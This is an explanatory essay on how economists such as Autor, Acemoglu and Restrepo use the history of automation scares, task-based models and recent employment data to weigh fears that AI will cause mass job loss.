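# How Labor Economists Use Past Automation Scares to Answer Fears of AI Job Loss

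## Why did past waves of automation leave so many jobs?

Technological unemployment is job loss that occurs when machines take over people's work. For two centuries, workers, journalists and governments have warned that the newest machines would leave most people permanently without work, but total employment has kept growing. Labor economists have tried to explain why, and they now use both this record and their explanations to answer fears about artificial intelligence.

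One of the best-known explanations comes from David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), he argued that when machines or software take over work that people did before, the remaining human work usually becomes more valuable. He did not claim that automation always creates as many jobs as it destroys. Whether a particular group of workers benefits depends on conditions that may not hold, and popular versions of the argument tend to omit them.

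### The scares and the record

Autor begins with the Luddites, English textile artisans who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century, and then turns to a less well-remembered scare. In February 1961, TIME magazine ran a story called "The Automation Jobless". Its writers granted that service and office jobs had so far made up for many of the lost factory jobs. But they worried that automation had begun to reach the office as well, and that new industries had little use for the unskilled workers who were losing their jobs.

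By the mid-1960s, the worry had grown into what McGee's *Confronting Automation* describes as an "automation panic" over computer-directed machines that could run assembly lines, do secretarial work and perhaps even replace managers. In August 1964 President Lyndon Johnson signed a law creating a fourteen-member commission of inquiry, which included the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM. The commission had to explain a real rise in unemployment, which had stood near 3 percent at the end of the Korean War and had settled at a higher level after each later recession.

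The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), blamed unemployment on weak demand. It reasoned that for unemployment to fall, output must grow faster than the combined growth rates of output per hour and the labor force, less any fall in working hours. US output grew by 5.2 percent a year between 1947 and 1953, but by only 2.4 percent a year between 1953 and 1960, just as labor force growth sped up. After the government cut taxes in 1964, unemployment fell even though technological change had not slowed, which the commission took as strong support for its diagnosis. The unemployment rate was 3.8 percent by the time the report came out in February 1966, according to the blog Conversable Economist (2014).

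This report is the source of the line "technology eliminates jobs, not work". The next sentence is just as important: it says economic policy must continually raise purchasing power in step with productive capacity. The commission's reassurance about the coming decade depended on governments doing this.

The commission also wanted to protect people who lost out. It recommended "a floor under family income", but only asked Congress to study one way of providing it, a negative income tax, under which the Treasury pays households whose income falls below a set level. It was thinking mainly of people who could not earn, such as the old and the disabled, and described its concern as "economic progress, not fear of technological change". For workers whom no employer would hire, it proposed public jobs, about 500,000 to begin with, at a cost of perhaps $2 billion. Autor, relying on a newspaper story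 of the time, describes the income recommendation a little differently, as a guaranteed minimum income for every family, and reads it as a sign of how severe the commission thought the disruption was.

The longer record supports the commission's view on total employment. In 1900, 41 percent of US workers worked in agriculture, and by 2000 only 2 percent did, mostly because of machinery and other new technology. Yet the share of the population in work rose over the century, even as women moved from the home into paid jobs, and unemployment rose and fell with the business cycle with no visible long-run increase. These figures show that mass automation and high employment have long coexisted, but they do not show why, and judging whether the pattern will hold requires knowing the reason.

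### How machines raise the value of human work

Autor explains this by treating a job as a bundle of tasks, which are single pieces of work such as counting banknotes or calming an angry customer. A machine substitutes for a worker in the tasks it takes over, as when payroll software replaces the clerk who did the sums. An input is a complement when it becomes more valuable because another input has become cheaper or better. Cheap calculation made the accountant who can interpret the results more useful, so the accountant's judgment is a complement to the software. Most jobs contain both kinds of task, and Autor complains that journalists and many experts count the substitution and overlook the complements.

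To show why the leftover tasks gain value he borrows the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, production is a chain of steps, and a failure at any one step ruins the whole product. The chance of success is therefore the reliability of every step multiplied together:

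q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

When a product depends on several steps all going right, improving one step is worth more if the others are reliable. Suppose a good is worth $100 if all five steps in making it succeed and nothing otherwise, and four of the steps each succeed 70 percent of the time. The chance that all four succeed is about 24 percent, so raising the reliability of the fifth step from 80 to 90 percent adds only about $2.40 to the expected value. If machines then perform the first four steps with 99 percent reliability each, the same improvement in the fifth step, which a person still does, adds about $9.60. The worker's care and skill at that step are worth four times as much, even though the worker is no more skilled than before.

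Automation can make the remaining human work more valuable only while some step still needs a person, and even then it does not automatically create more jobs. A firm whose workers each produce ten times as much needs fewer of them unless it sells far more. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, describes how demand grew enough to add jobs in weaving. During the nineteenth century, power looms took over more than 98 percent of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth, so output had to grow about fiftyfold to keep the same number of weavers busy. It grew by more than that because competition pushed down the price of cloth and people bought far more of it, and the number of factory weaving jobs rose.

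As farming became more productive, households spent a shrinking share of their income on food, and farm work dwindled. Autor argues that this need not reduce total employment, because people can spend the money they save on one thing on another. The car ruined the trades of blacksmiths and stable hands, but motels and fast-food restaurants then opened along the roads to serve motorists. Richer households also buy more restaurant meals, haircuts and cleaning, services that new technology has hardly changed. Spending shifts toward such services only if buyers do not too readily replace them with the goods that machines have made cheap. In economists' terms, the elasticity of substitution between the two sectors must be no greater than one.

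There is good evidence that people's wants have kept pace with productivity so far. Autor calculates that a US worker on the average weekly wage of 2015, $858, could earn the average worker's income for all of 1915 in about 17 weeks. That income was $633, or about $14,700 in 2015 prices. Almost nobody chooses to work 17 weeks a year and live at the standard of 1915. People in rich countries do work fewer hours than their great-grandparents and retire for longer, but they spend much of the extra leisure on shopping, travel and eating out, which adds to demand. This evidence doesn't show whether people or machines will do the work of meeting those wants.

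### Who gains and who does not

All this concerns the economy as a whole. Autor says the outcome for particular workers depends on which tasks they do, how easily other people can enter the same work, and how demand responds to lower prices and higher incomes.

The tasks come first because workers gain from the tasks a technology complements only if they can do them. A construction worker who is expert with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator will generally see wages fall as excavators spread. Ease of entry matters because newcomers can compete the gains away. Autor gives real estate as an extreme example. When house prices rose, so many people became brokers that, according to a study he cites, the average broker earned no more than before. Demand can behave very differently from one product to another, as the earlier examples of cloth and food show. Health care resembles cloth in that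 people have spent a growing share of income on it as its technology has improved.

Someone who cites Autor's theory to promise that an occupation will survive AI has to show that its workers do tasks the machines cannot do, that large numbers of new workers cannot enter the occupation, and that customers will buy more of what it produces as the price falls.

### The bank tellers

The example people remember from the essay is the bank teller, which Autor took from Bessen's work. US banks introduced cash machines in the 1970s, and the number of machines rose from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010. The number of tellers still rose from 500,000 in 1980 to roughly 550,000 in 2010, although their share of the labor force fell because the labor force grew faster.

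Bessen traces this to two changes with opposite effects on teller jobs. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers needed to run a branch in the average urban market fell from 20 to 13. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Together, these changes imply that urban banks needed about 7 percent fewer tellers (0.65 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93), rather than the 35 percent fewer they would have needed without the new branches. This estimate should not be expected to match the national rise from 500,000 to 550,000 tellers, because the two sets of figures cover different years and one leaves out rural branches.

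Tellers' work also changed. They handled less cash and spent more time getting to know customers and selling them loans, credit cards and investments. This shift is an example of the O-ring logic, and it hurt tellers who could count money but not sell.

It is less clear how much of the growth in bank branches was due to ATMs. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) notes that many states relaxed their limits on bank branches in the 1980s and 1990s, and Autor also mentions this deregulation. Some of those branches would presumably have opened without ATMs, so the example cannot isolate the effect of automation.

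Autor warned against treating the bank teller case as typical, but he told a simpler story in *Why are there still so many jobs?*, a TEDx talk with the same title as his essay. He said the number of tellers had roughly doubled since the cash machine arrived, from about a quarter of a million in 1970 to half a million. The essay gives a figure of 500,000 for 1980. If the two counts are comparable, nearly all the growth came in the 1970s, when cash machines were still new, which makes the doubling much weaker evidence than it sounds.

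Teller employment has fallen since 2010, reversing its earlier growth. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the number of tellers at 339,200 in 2025, nearly two-fifths below Autor's figure for 2010 and about a third below his figure for 1980. The bureau expects the number to fall to 294,500 by 2035. Its separate survey of employers, which is not strictly comparable with these numbers, also shows a decline. *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007* lists 607,960 tellers, and the bureau reported 423,570 for May 2020. Most of the decline therefore came before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

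Smartphones reduced the need for bank branches, as Oks (2026) argues in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*. Customers who can deposit a check by phone have little reason to visit a bank, and banks have been closing branches. Video kiosks and more capable cash machines are also expected to cut the number of tellers in each remaining branch. Both factors in the earlier multiplication, the number of branches and the number of tellers per branch, are now shrinking, whereas growth in the first used to make up for the decline in the second.

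Some economists still find the story of bank tellers reassuring. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, includes the later decline in the account. The cash machine automated a task, while mobile banking automated the whole trip to the bank, and the share of customers who used branches as their main way of banking fell from 36 percent in 2007 to 9 percent in 2025. Schickling, who works for the investment company Vanguard, thinks today's AI is closer to the cash machine. That may be true, but we can't infer it from the history of tellers. The history does show that an occupation can survive automation for thirty years, most of a working life, and then shrink quickly when a different technology removes the demand that had protected it.

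This is compatible with Autor's account of total employment, which never required any particular occupation to survive. The decline of farm work had already shown that it didn't need to. But bank tellers are a poor example for the idea that automated jobs come back.

### What Autor did not claim

Autor considered the quality of jobs separately from their number, and his findings on quality were much less encouraging. Computers were best at routine tasks, which follow rules a programmer can write down. Such tasks fill many middle-wage jobs, including bookkeeping, clerical work, and repetitive production. Computers were much worse at tasks whose rules people cannot state. These tasks are found both in well-paid professions that involve solving new problems or persuading people and in low-paid jobs such as cleaning rooms or caring for patients at home. As computers spread, employment grew at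 both ends of the pay scale and shrank in the middle, a pattern economists call job polarization.

In the United States, four middle-skill groups (sales, office and administrative staff, production workers, and operators and laborers) fell from 60 percent of employment in 1979 to 46 percent in 2012. Middle-wage occupations' share of employment also fell between 1993 and 2010 in all 16 European countries for which Autor gives figures. He treats technology as only one of several causes. Trade with China, weaker unions and changes in the minimum wage acted at the same time, and he doubts that anyone can cleanly separate their effects.

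Autor's three conditions help explain why pay did not follow the same pattern as employment. All three favored professionals, because computers complemented their work, demand for it kept growing, and newcomers needed years of study to compete with them. Cleaners and kitchen staff got little direct help from computers, and almost anyone could enter their jobs. Wages in such manual jobs rose in the tight labor market of the 1990s and then fell after 2000, even as the number of jobs grew faster. Autor's "strong hunch" was that people displaced from middle-skill work had crowded into these jobs. He also acknowledged that growth in high-skill jobs slowed markedly after 2000, which his theory did not predict.

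Autor did not expect middle-skill jobs to keep disappearing indefinitely. Many of them, such as nurse technician, electrician and plumber, mix routine technical tasks with judgment and personal contact, and he thought employers could not split off the routine tasks without a serious loss of quality. But workers would need training for these jobs, and expanding education has been slow in the past. In 1900 a typical young, native-born American had left school after the sixth to eighth grade, and the United States took roughly four decades to provide high school for everyone. Autor describes such adjustments as "neither rapid, automatic, nor cheap". Bessen makes a similar point about the Industrial Revolution, when factory wages stagnated for decades before technical skills and training became standardized, too late to help people whose working lives fell within those decades.

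Autor did not offer the record as a guarantee. He wrote that no "fundamental economic law" ensures that every adult can earn a living from sound mind and good character alone. Market economies distribute most income through wages, which depend on labor being scarce. If machines made labor superfluous, society would be very rich and would have to decide who owned the wealth, which he did not expect to be easy. In 2015 he thought this was not close to happening.

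## When does automation raise or lower demand for workers?

Autor explains why the work left to people can gain value when machines take over the rest, but not how large that gain must be to make up for the tasks people lose. *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), by Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo, then at Boston University, measures the gain and the loss on the same scale. It uses a model they had developed in several papers the year before, in which automation can lower the demand for workers even while it makes the economy more productive. The outcome depends on how much the machines save and on whether new tasks for people appear.

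### Dividing tasks between people and machines

Making and selling a shirt takes tasks such as design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and marketing, and a person or a machine could do each one. Acemoglu and Restrepo place all tasks on a line in increasing order of people's advantage over machines. The line runs from N − 1 to N, so its length is always 1. Machines do the tasks up to a point I, and people do those above it.

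Automation moves I upward. New tasks that suit people raise N, the top of the range, and the oldest tasks, which machines were already doing, drop off the bottom. Fixing the length of the range only simplifies the mathematics, and the main results hold without it.

The labor share is the part of the value produced that goes to workers. In the simplest case, where each task accounts for a fixed share of spending, it equals the length of the stretch that people cover:

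labor share = N − I

Multiplying this by output gives the wage bill, the total that employers pay for labor:

wage bill = output × labor share

Acemoglu and Restrepo measure labor demand by the wage bill. When the wage bill falls, the result may be fewer jobs, lower pay or both, and this version of the model doesn't determine which.

Suppose that output is 100, machines do 40 percent of the tasks, and people do the other 60 percent and earn 60. Automation then raises the machines' share of tasks to 50 percent, which cuts labor's share of output to 50 percent. If output stayed at 100, the wage bill would fall to 50. This loss is the displacement effect. But cheaper production increases output, which raises demand for the tasks people still do. This gain is the productivity effect. The wage bill returns to 60 only if output grows by 20 percent.

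| | I | N | Labor share | Output | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 0.4 | 1.0 | 60% | 100 | 60 |
| Automation with a small gain in output | 0.5 | 1.0 | 50% | 105 | 52.5 |
| Automation with a large gain in output | 0.5 | 1.0 | 50% | 125 | 62.5 |
| Small gain, plus new tasks | 0.5 | 1.1 | 60% | 105 | 63 |

Even when output rises to 125, the wage bill grows by only about 4 percent, so pay falls far behind productivity. New tasks can close this gap through the reinstatement effect. If they raise N to 1.1, the labor share returns to 60 percent. The last row of the table leaves output at 105, but new tasks would normally raise output too, because they put people to work where they have the greatest advantage. In the model, new tasks therefore always increase labor demand.

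### Why mediocre machines are worse for workers

Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore argue that "brilliant" machines threaten workers less than "so-so technologies", which are just good enough for firms to adopt. Both kinds take tasks away from people, but so-so technologies barely reduce the cost of production. They give the example of automated customer service, which replaced human representatives but which most people consider poor.

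Workers as a whole gain only if the saving is very large. In the worked example, machines take over a tenth of all tasks. The paper's formulas imply that output rises to 105 if machines do those tasks for roughly 40 percent less than workers did. Output would reach the break-even point of 120 only if machines did them for about a sixth of what workers cost. This calculation holds the amount of machinery fixed. If firms added machinery over time, output would grow further and a smaller saving would be enough.

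Automation also saves more where labor is scarce and expensive, so the same machine has a larger productivity effect there. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that this may explain why workers appear to have fared better under automation in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where the workforce is aging quickly, than in the United States. Their earlier research linked industrial robots to lower labor demand in the US industries and local areas that used them most.

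Many improvements in technology don't displace anyone. When a better robot replaces an older one, workers keep all their tasks, and the cheaper output generally raises demand for their work. Economists therefore can't predict a technology's effect on workers just from knowing that it increases productivity.

### Farm machinery and the growth of industry

The mechanization of US farming is the paper's main historical case. From about 1850 to 1870, as horse-powered reapers and harvesters replaced manual work, the labor share in agriculture fell from 33 to 17 percent. Farming then made up about a third of the economy, so displacement on this scale could have lowered labor demand across the country, but it rose.

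Part of the reason was that economic activity moved from farms to industry, where workers received a larger share of each dollar produced (the labor share). If $10 of production moves from a sector with a labor share of 17 percent to one with a labor share of 47 percent, total wages rise by $3. Economists call this the composition effect. The labor share within industry also rose, from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute this second rise to new tasks, pointing to the growth of factory jobs in farm equipment and cotton milling, and later of clerical work.

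On this reading, demand for workers held up despite mechanization because a labor-intensive sector was expanding and gaining new tasks at the same time. Better farm machinery does not guarantee either development. The figures also cover the whole economy, so they do not show whether the farmhands who lost work got the factory jobs.

### Why labor demand slowed after 1987

Acemoglu and Restrepo then applied the model to the US private sector after the Second World War. They used the wage bill per person, so that population growth would not look like rising demand for labor, and split growth in the wage bill per person into parts. The table gives the main parts, in percent a year.

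| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the wage bill per person | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Productivity effect | 2.4 | 1.54 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |

In the four decades before 1987, automation removed a lot of demand for labor (displacement), but new tasks added back almost exactly as much (reinstatement), so the wage bill grew about as fast as output. After 1987, displacement sped up and reinstatement slowed. The resulting gap of 0.35 percentage points a year lowered labor demand by about 10 percent over thirty years. In manufacturing, displacement alone reduced labor demand by about 1.1 percent a year. The move from manufacturing to services did little to offset this, because the two sectors have similar labor shares, unlike farming and industry in the nineteenth century.

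The weaker productivity effect, however, contributed more to the slowdown than displacement did. It accounts for 0.86 of the 1.17-percentage-point fall in the growth of the wage bill per person, or nearly three-quarters. Acemoglu and Restrepo measure this effect as growth in output per person, whatever its source, so it includes far more than the gains from automation.

They suspect that weak productivity growth is connected to the changing balance between automation and new tasks. Fewer new tasks mean fewer chances to raise productivity, and firms may have automated work where the savings were small. US tax rules encourage this by subsidizing equipment and taxing payrolls. They offer these as possible explanations and say they do not have complete answers.

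### What a falling labor share can and cannot reveal

No statistical agency counts the tasks that pass from people to machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred them from the labor shares of 43 industries in the earlier period and 61 in the later one. They started from the general version of their formula:

labor share = 1 / (1 + ((1 − Γ) / Γ) × (r / w)^(1 − σ))

Here Γ is the share of tasks that people do, which in the simplest case is N − I. The costs of labor and machinery, each adjusted for productivity, are w and r, and σ measures how easily producers can replace one task with another. If σ is 1, the cost term drops out and the labor share is Γ. Acemoglu and Restrepo set σ at 0.8, so the labor share rises a little when labor becomes more expensive relative to machinery.

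For each industry, Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated how much of the change in the labor share came from changing costs, and attributed the rest to a change in who does the tasks. They assumed that in any five-year period an industry either automates or gains new tasks, so they counted an unexplained fall in the labor share as displacement and an unexplained rise as reinstatement. If an industry did both at once, the two effects would partly cancel out and the method would understate each of them.

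The weakness of this approach is that things other than automation can lower the labor share. Suppose an industry pays $60 in wages out of every $100 of value it produces. Its firms then gain market power and raise their markups, the gap between price and cost, so the same goods sell for $110. The labor share falls to about 55 percent, and economists using this method would count the fall as displacement even though no machine has taken over a task. A similar error would occur if employers became better able to pay workers less than their work is worth. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that either change could distort their estimates and leave the problem to later research.

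They did check their results against more direct signs of automation. Between 1987 and 2017, tasks shifted away from labor more in industries that adopted more robots or started with more routine jobs. The shift was more favorable to labor in industries with more new job titles. These relationships held after they adjusted for Chinese imports and offshoring, although the one for routine jobs became less certain.

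So the estimates do seem to pick up automation and new tasks. But each of these measures alone accounts for only 8 to 18 percent of the variation between industries, so markups could matter as well. The checks also cover only the later period, so the finding that displacement and reinstatement balanced before 1987 rests entirely on the labor shares and the assumptions used to interpret them.

### Looking for new work directly

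Economists can also study reinstatement by looking for the new tasks themselves. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) used the US Census Bureau's index of about 35,000 occupational titles, which the bureau uses to classify the jobs people write on its forms. Staff add a title when enough people report it. They added "Mental-health counselor" in 1970, "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "Sommelier" in 2010. By comparing editions of the index, the researchers estimated that about 60 percent of US workers in 2018 were in specialties added since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent among production workers.

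This figure does not show that new tasks made up for lost ones. The Census Bureau does not systematically remove old titles when the work disappears, so the index can't measure how much work has been lost. If an economy with 100 jobs loses 80 and gains 30 new ones, 60 percent of its 50 jobs are new, even though employment has halved. US employment grew over these decades, but the 60 percent figure doesn't show whether new tasks were the reason.

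The figure is also less exact than it sounds. Sommeliers and counselors existed long before the bureau listed them, and many new titles mark a specialty within an old trade. The bureau also doesn't report how many people hold each title, so the researchers assumed that if 5 percent of the titles within an occupation were new, 5 percent of its workers held them.

Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, tested this assumption using job descriptions people wrote in Census Bureau surveys between 2011 and 2023. They found that 18.3 percent of workers were in jobs introduced since 1970, whereas the older method gives about one in three. The direct count is probably somewhat low, because the researchers required a closer match to class a job as new. Still, the difference suggests that the 60 percent estimate, which covers a longer period, may be too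 high.

### Automation and augmentation since 1980

The 2024 study also examined which inventions lead to new work. The researchers compared the text of US patents with descriptions of occupations. They classed a patent as automation for an occupation if it resembled the tasks workers did. A 1976 patent for an automatic mail processor, for example, counted as automation for mail handlers. Patents that resembled what an occupation produced were classed as augmentation, meaning they improve or extend that output, as a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails did for beauty workers. One patent can be both, and occupations with many automation patents usually had many augmentation patents too.

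New job titles appeared faster in occupations with more augmentation patents, while automation patents had no such effect. An occupation with 10 percent more exposure to augmentation gained about 0.36 percent in employment over a decade, and one with 10 percent more exposure to automation lost about 0.42 percent. Autor and colleagues based these estimates on breakthrough patents from two decades earlier to get closer to cause and effect.

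Their results suggest that automation reduced labor demand more after 1980 than in the four decades before, while the benefits of augmentation did not grow to match. Acemoglu and Restrepo reached a similar conclusion from quite different evidence, on labor shares. MIT News' *Does technology help or hurt employment* reports that the harm to employment after 1980 was more than twice the earlier level, and that technology has replaced more jobs than it has generated.

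The paper itself warns that its measures of exposure are too imprecise for definitive conclusions about the change between periods. Its estimates also compare occupations within the same industry, so they show which grew faster but can't by themselves give a national count of jobs gained and lost. Autor told MIT News that "there's no law these things have to be one-for-one balanced", though he added that every period had also created new work.

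### Who gets the new work

Before 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid production and clerical jobs. Since then it has appeared mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services, the same split Autor had described for employment as a whole. For people without a college degree, new work is now more likely to be in health and personal services. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026) describes these jobs as generally lower-paid and less specialized than the new production and office jobs of earlier decades.

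The direct count shows that workers under 30, people with more education and city dwellers are the most likely to hold new jobs. Even within the same occupation, industry and county, people with advanced degrees are 2.9 percentage points more likely than high school graduates to hold one.

New work pays about 17 percent more than existing work on average, mostly because new job titles cluster in well-paid occupations. When Autor and colleagues compared similar people in the same occupation, industry and county, the premium fell to 1.8 percent. It was 3.8 percent for new work linked to technology and 1 percent for other new work. The researchers could not fully rule out that new work pays more because more capable people choose it.

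The pay premium is smaller in older specialties. Jobs introduced between 2000 and 2018 pay almost 5 percent more than comparable long-established work, those from the previous two decades about 1.6 percent more, and those from the 1970s nothing extra. The researchers think the premium shrinks as more people learn the skills. In MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers* (2026), Autor gives the example of driving a car, which was once a scarce skill. If they are right, the premium will last only if the economy keeps creating new specialties.

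Among people followed in census records from 1940 to 1950, 19 percent of those in new work in 1940 were also in new work in 1950, compared with 7.2 percent of those who started in established jobs. The records do not identify people who had lost their jobs to machines, but they suggest that new specialties draw heavily on workers who have already mastered one.

Demand can expand opportunities for new kinds of work. During the Second World War, the US government paid for large manufacturing plants in some counties. By 1950, the share of workers in new kinds of work was 0.35 percentage points higher in those counties than in similar counties without plants, though the shares had not differed in 1940. People who had lived there before the plants arrived were also more likely to move into new kinds of work, so these jobs did not all go to newcomers.

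## Do fears of AI job loss repeat the lump-of-labor mistake?

The lump-of-labor fallacy is the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out. If that were true, every hour of work a machine did would be an hour lost to people. Economists have long used the term to criticize proposals for shorter working hours, and they and investors now use it against fears about AI. Some of these fears do make this mistake, but others do not assume a fixed amount of work.

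### A phrase from the 1890s

The British economist David Schloss named the fallacy in 1891, in an article about piece-work, or paying workers for each item they produce. Many workers disliked piece-work, and Schloss blamed what he called "the theory of the Lump of Labour", a phrase he took from working-class slang. Workers who held this theory thought the amount of work was fixed, so each of them should limit how much they did to leave some for the others.

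Later writers used the lump-of-labor charge against campaigns for shorter hours, as Walker recounts in *The "Lump-of-Labor" Case Against Work-Sharing*. Schloss had said the theory had nothing to do with the length of the working day, and he favored an eight-hour day. Walker's main complaint is that economists who make the charge offer no evidence that their opponents hold the belief. Economists also disagree about why the belief is wrong. Walker found three economics dictionaries that define the fallacy the same way, but in explaining the error, one stresses wages, another government policy and the third new consumer wants.

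People can favor shorter hours without believing that the amount of work is fixed. The economist Sydney Chapman argued in 1909 that rested workers produce more per hour, so a shorter day may reduce output only slightly or even increase it. Walker (2007), in *Why economists dislike a lump of labor*, concludes that accusing people of the lump-of-labor fallacy may have obstructed a useful discussion of working time.

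The lump-of-labor idea predates its name. *‘A Certain Quantity of Labour to be Performed’* traces it to Thomas Chalmers, an early nineteenth-century Scottish church leader and political economist. Chalmers wrote that just offering labor more cheaply could not "generally speaking" increase the quantity of work much. He was claiming that demand responds weakly to price, which was true of food but not of cloth.

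The growth of employment since 1900 still contradicts the belief that the amount of work is fixed. But Walker's criticism applies to the AI debate too: economists have to check what a person assumes before accusing them of the fallacy.

### Economists and investors make different claims

In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson, both of MIT, reject the lump-of-labor fallacy and a related "lump of expertise fallacy", the belief that there is only so much new expertise for people to master. They cite recent occupations such as web designer and data scientist as counterexamples. They also note that economists have worried about the opposite problem, that scientists must study longer and longer to reach the frontier of their field.

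Autor and Thompson expect demand for new expertise in the AI era, but say the demand may come too slowly, or the expertise may be too hard for displaced workers to acquire, to make up for the losses. The people who gain are usually not the people who lost. For example, few displaced factory workers became programmers.

Employment growth in an occupation also does not necessarily raise wages. Over about four decades, employment of US inventory clerks rose by 175 percent while their wages fell by 13 percent. Autor and Thompson explain that software took over the more expert parts of the job, so more people could do the remaining work.

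The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz made a much stronger claim in May 2026, when it published *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy* by David George, a general partner. George calls the fear of a permanent underclass the lump-of-labor fallacy "with updated branding". He grants that AI will eliminate some jobs and that some transitions will be painful. But he dismisses the prospect of permanent, economy-wide unemployment and argues that productivity gains should increase demand for labor.

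George's examples show that the amount of work is not fixed, but they provide less evidence about what happened to the workers involved. He writes that spreadsheets eliminated about 1 million bookkeeping jobs in the United States and created about 1.5 million jobs for financial analysts, but the new analysts were not necessarily former bookkeepers. Travel agency employment has halved since 2000, while average weekly earnings at the agencies rose from 87 to 99 percent of the overall average. George takes this as good news for the agents who stayed, though the average would also rise if lower-paid agents left.

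Andreessen Horowitz has billions invested in AI companies, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*, notes that public fear of job losses could hurt them. That is a reason to check George's argument carefully, but it does not make it wrong. A more serious problem is that George claims a job apocalypse could happen only if human wants and ideas suddenly stopped growing, when it could also happen if wants kept growing and machines met them.

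### The argument from history

Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. Earlier predictions of lasting mass joblessness failed.
2. They failed because demand grew and new tasks for people appeared.
3. The same forces will work for AI.

If all three are true, AI will not cause lasting mass joblessness.

Predictions that automation would reduce total employment have repeatedly failed, including during the scare of the 1960s. But adjustment can take a long time, as the stagnant factory wages of the Industrial Revolution show. The record also covers only a handful of major technologies, so it is weak evidence for a rule about all technologies.

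There is good evidence that growing demand and new tasks kept employment up, but these forces vary in strength. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that after 1987, new tasks no longer created as much demand for labor as automation removed. If the 1966 commission was right about the 1964 tax cut, part of what looks like a natural recovery was the result of policy.

The premise that the same forces will work for AI needs its own support, because the total amount of work can grow without the added work going to people. Suppose an economy needs 100 units of work and people do 60 of them. AI then makes products so cheap that buyers want twice as much, so the economy needs 200 units. If people's share of the work falls to 25 percent, they do only 50 units. They would need a share of at least 30 percent to keep as much work as before.

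Some fears of AI job loss rest on the lump-of-labor fallacy. A forecaster might estimate future demand for customer service staff by taking today's number of inquiries and subtracting those a chatbot can answer. This assumes that cheaper service won't lead to more inquiries or new kinds of work. Other people expect plenty of new work but think AI will do most of it too. The economist Anton Korinek holds a view of this kind, and the lump-of-labor objection doesn't answer it because it doesn't assume a fixed amount of work.

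An economist who wants to answer fears of AI job loss has to show that there will still be enough valuable tasks in which people have an advantage, or which customers want a person to do. Past experience is only a partial guide, because power looms could not do the clerical work that factories created, while AI may be able to do some of the new work it creates. People who predict mass joblessness have to show that AI will do nearly all of tomorrow's tasks more cheaply than people can, not just that it can do many of today's.

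### How Autor and Gimbel apply the record

The Wall Street Journal asked three economists this question in June 2026. Autor summarized his theory in a reply quoted in MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*: "Technology automates, it complements and it creates new expertise and new work." He added that he did not expect human judgment, moral reasoning, empathy and know-how to lose all economic value. This goes beyond the historical pattern by naming abilities that might keep people in demand. But it is a weaker claim than a promise of good jobs, because an ability can keep some value without earning its owner a living.

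The other participants, according to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative (2026), were Korinek and Martha Gimbel of the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center. Gimbel uses history to address timing. She and her colleagues observed in an October 2025 report, quoted in TechRepublic's *Study: ChatGPT Hasn't Upended the US Job Market…Yet*, that technological disruption of workplaces has usually taken decades rather than months or years. In other words, a technology can be capable of doing a job long before most employers use it that way.

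A good example from George's essay is electricity. Around 1900, 5 percent of US factories ran their machines on electricity. By 1930, it supplied almost 80 percent of manufacturing power, after factories reorganized around individual motors.

Such a lag gives workers and governments time to adjust, but the eventual effect may still be large. Gimbel does not treat the lag as a reason for complacency. In Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, she says the pressing question about a technological shock is "how painful is it going to be?"

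### Stable totals and fewer young workers

Economists who offer reassurance about AI job loss most naturally cite the Budget Lab's analyses. Its researchers use a dissimilarity index to track the US occupational mix, which is the share of workers in each occupation. The index is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore an earlier mix. If clerks fell from 10 to 8 percent of workers, nurses rose from 5 to 7 percent and nothing else changed, the index would be 2 percent.

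If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the mix of jobs should shift unusually fast, away from those AI can do. In 2025 the Yale Budget Lab found that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the change had begun before AI was widespread, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). The lab's analysis of October 14, 2026 still found no clear sign that shifts in the mix were tied to AI's arrival. It also found no connection between measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

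The best-known evidence on the other side comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford University study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). It uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, and sorts occupations into five groups by how much a language model could speed up their tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the most exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

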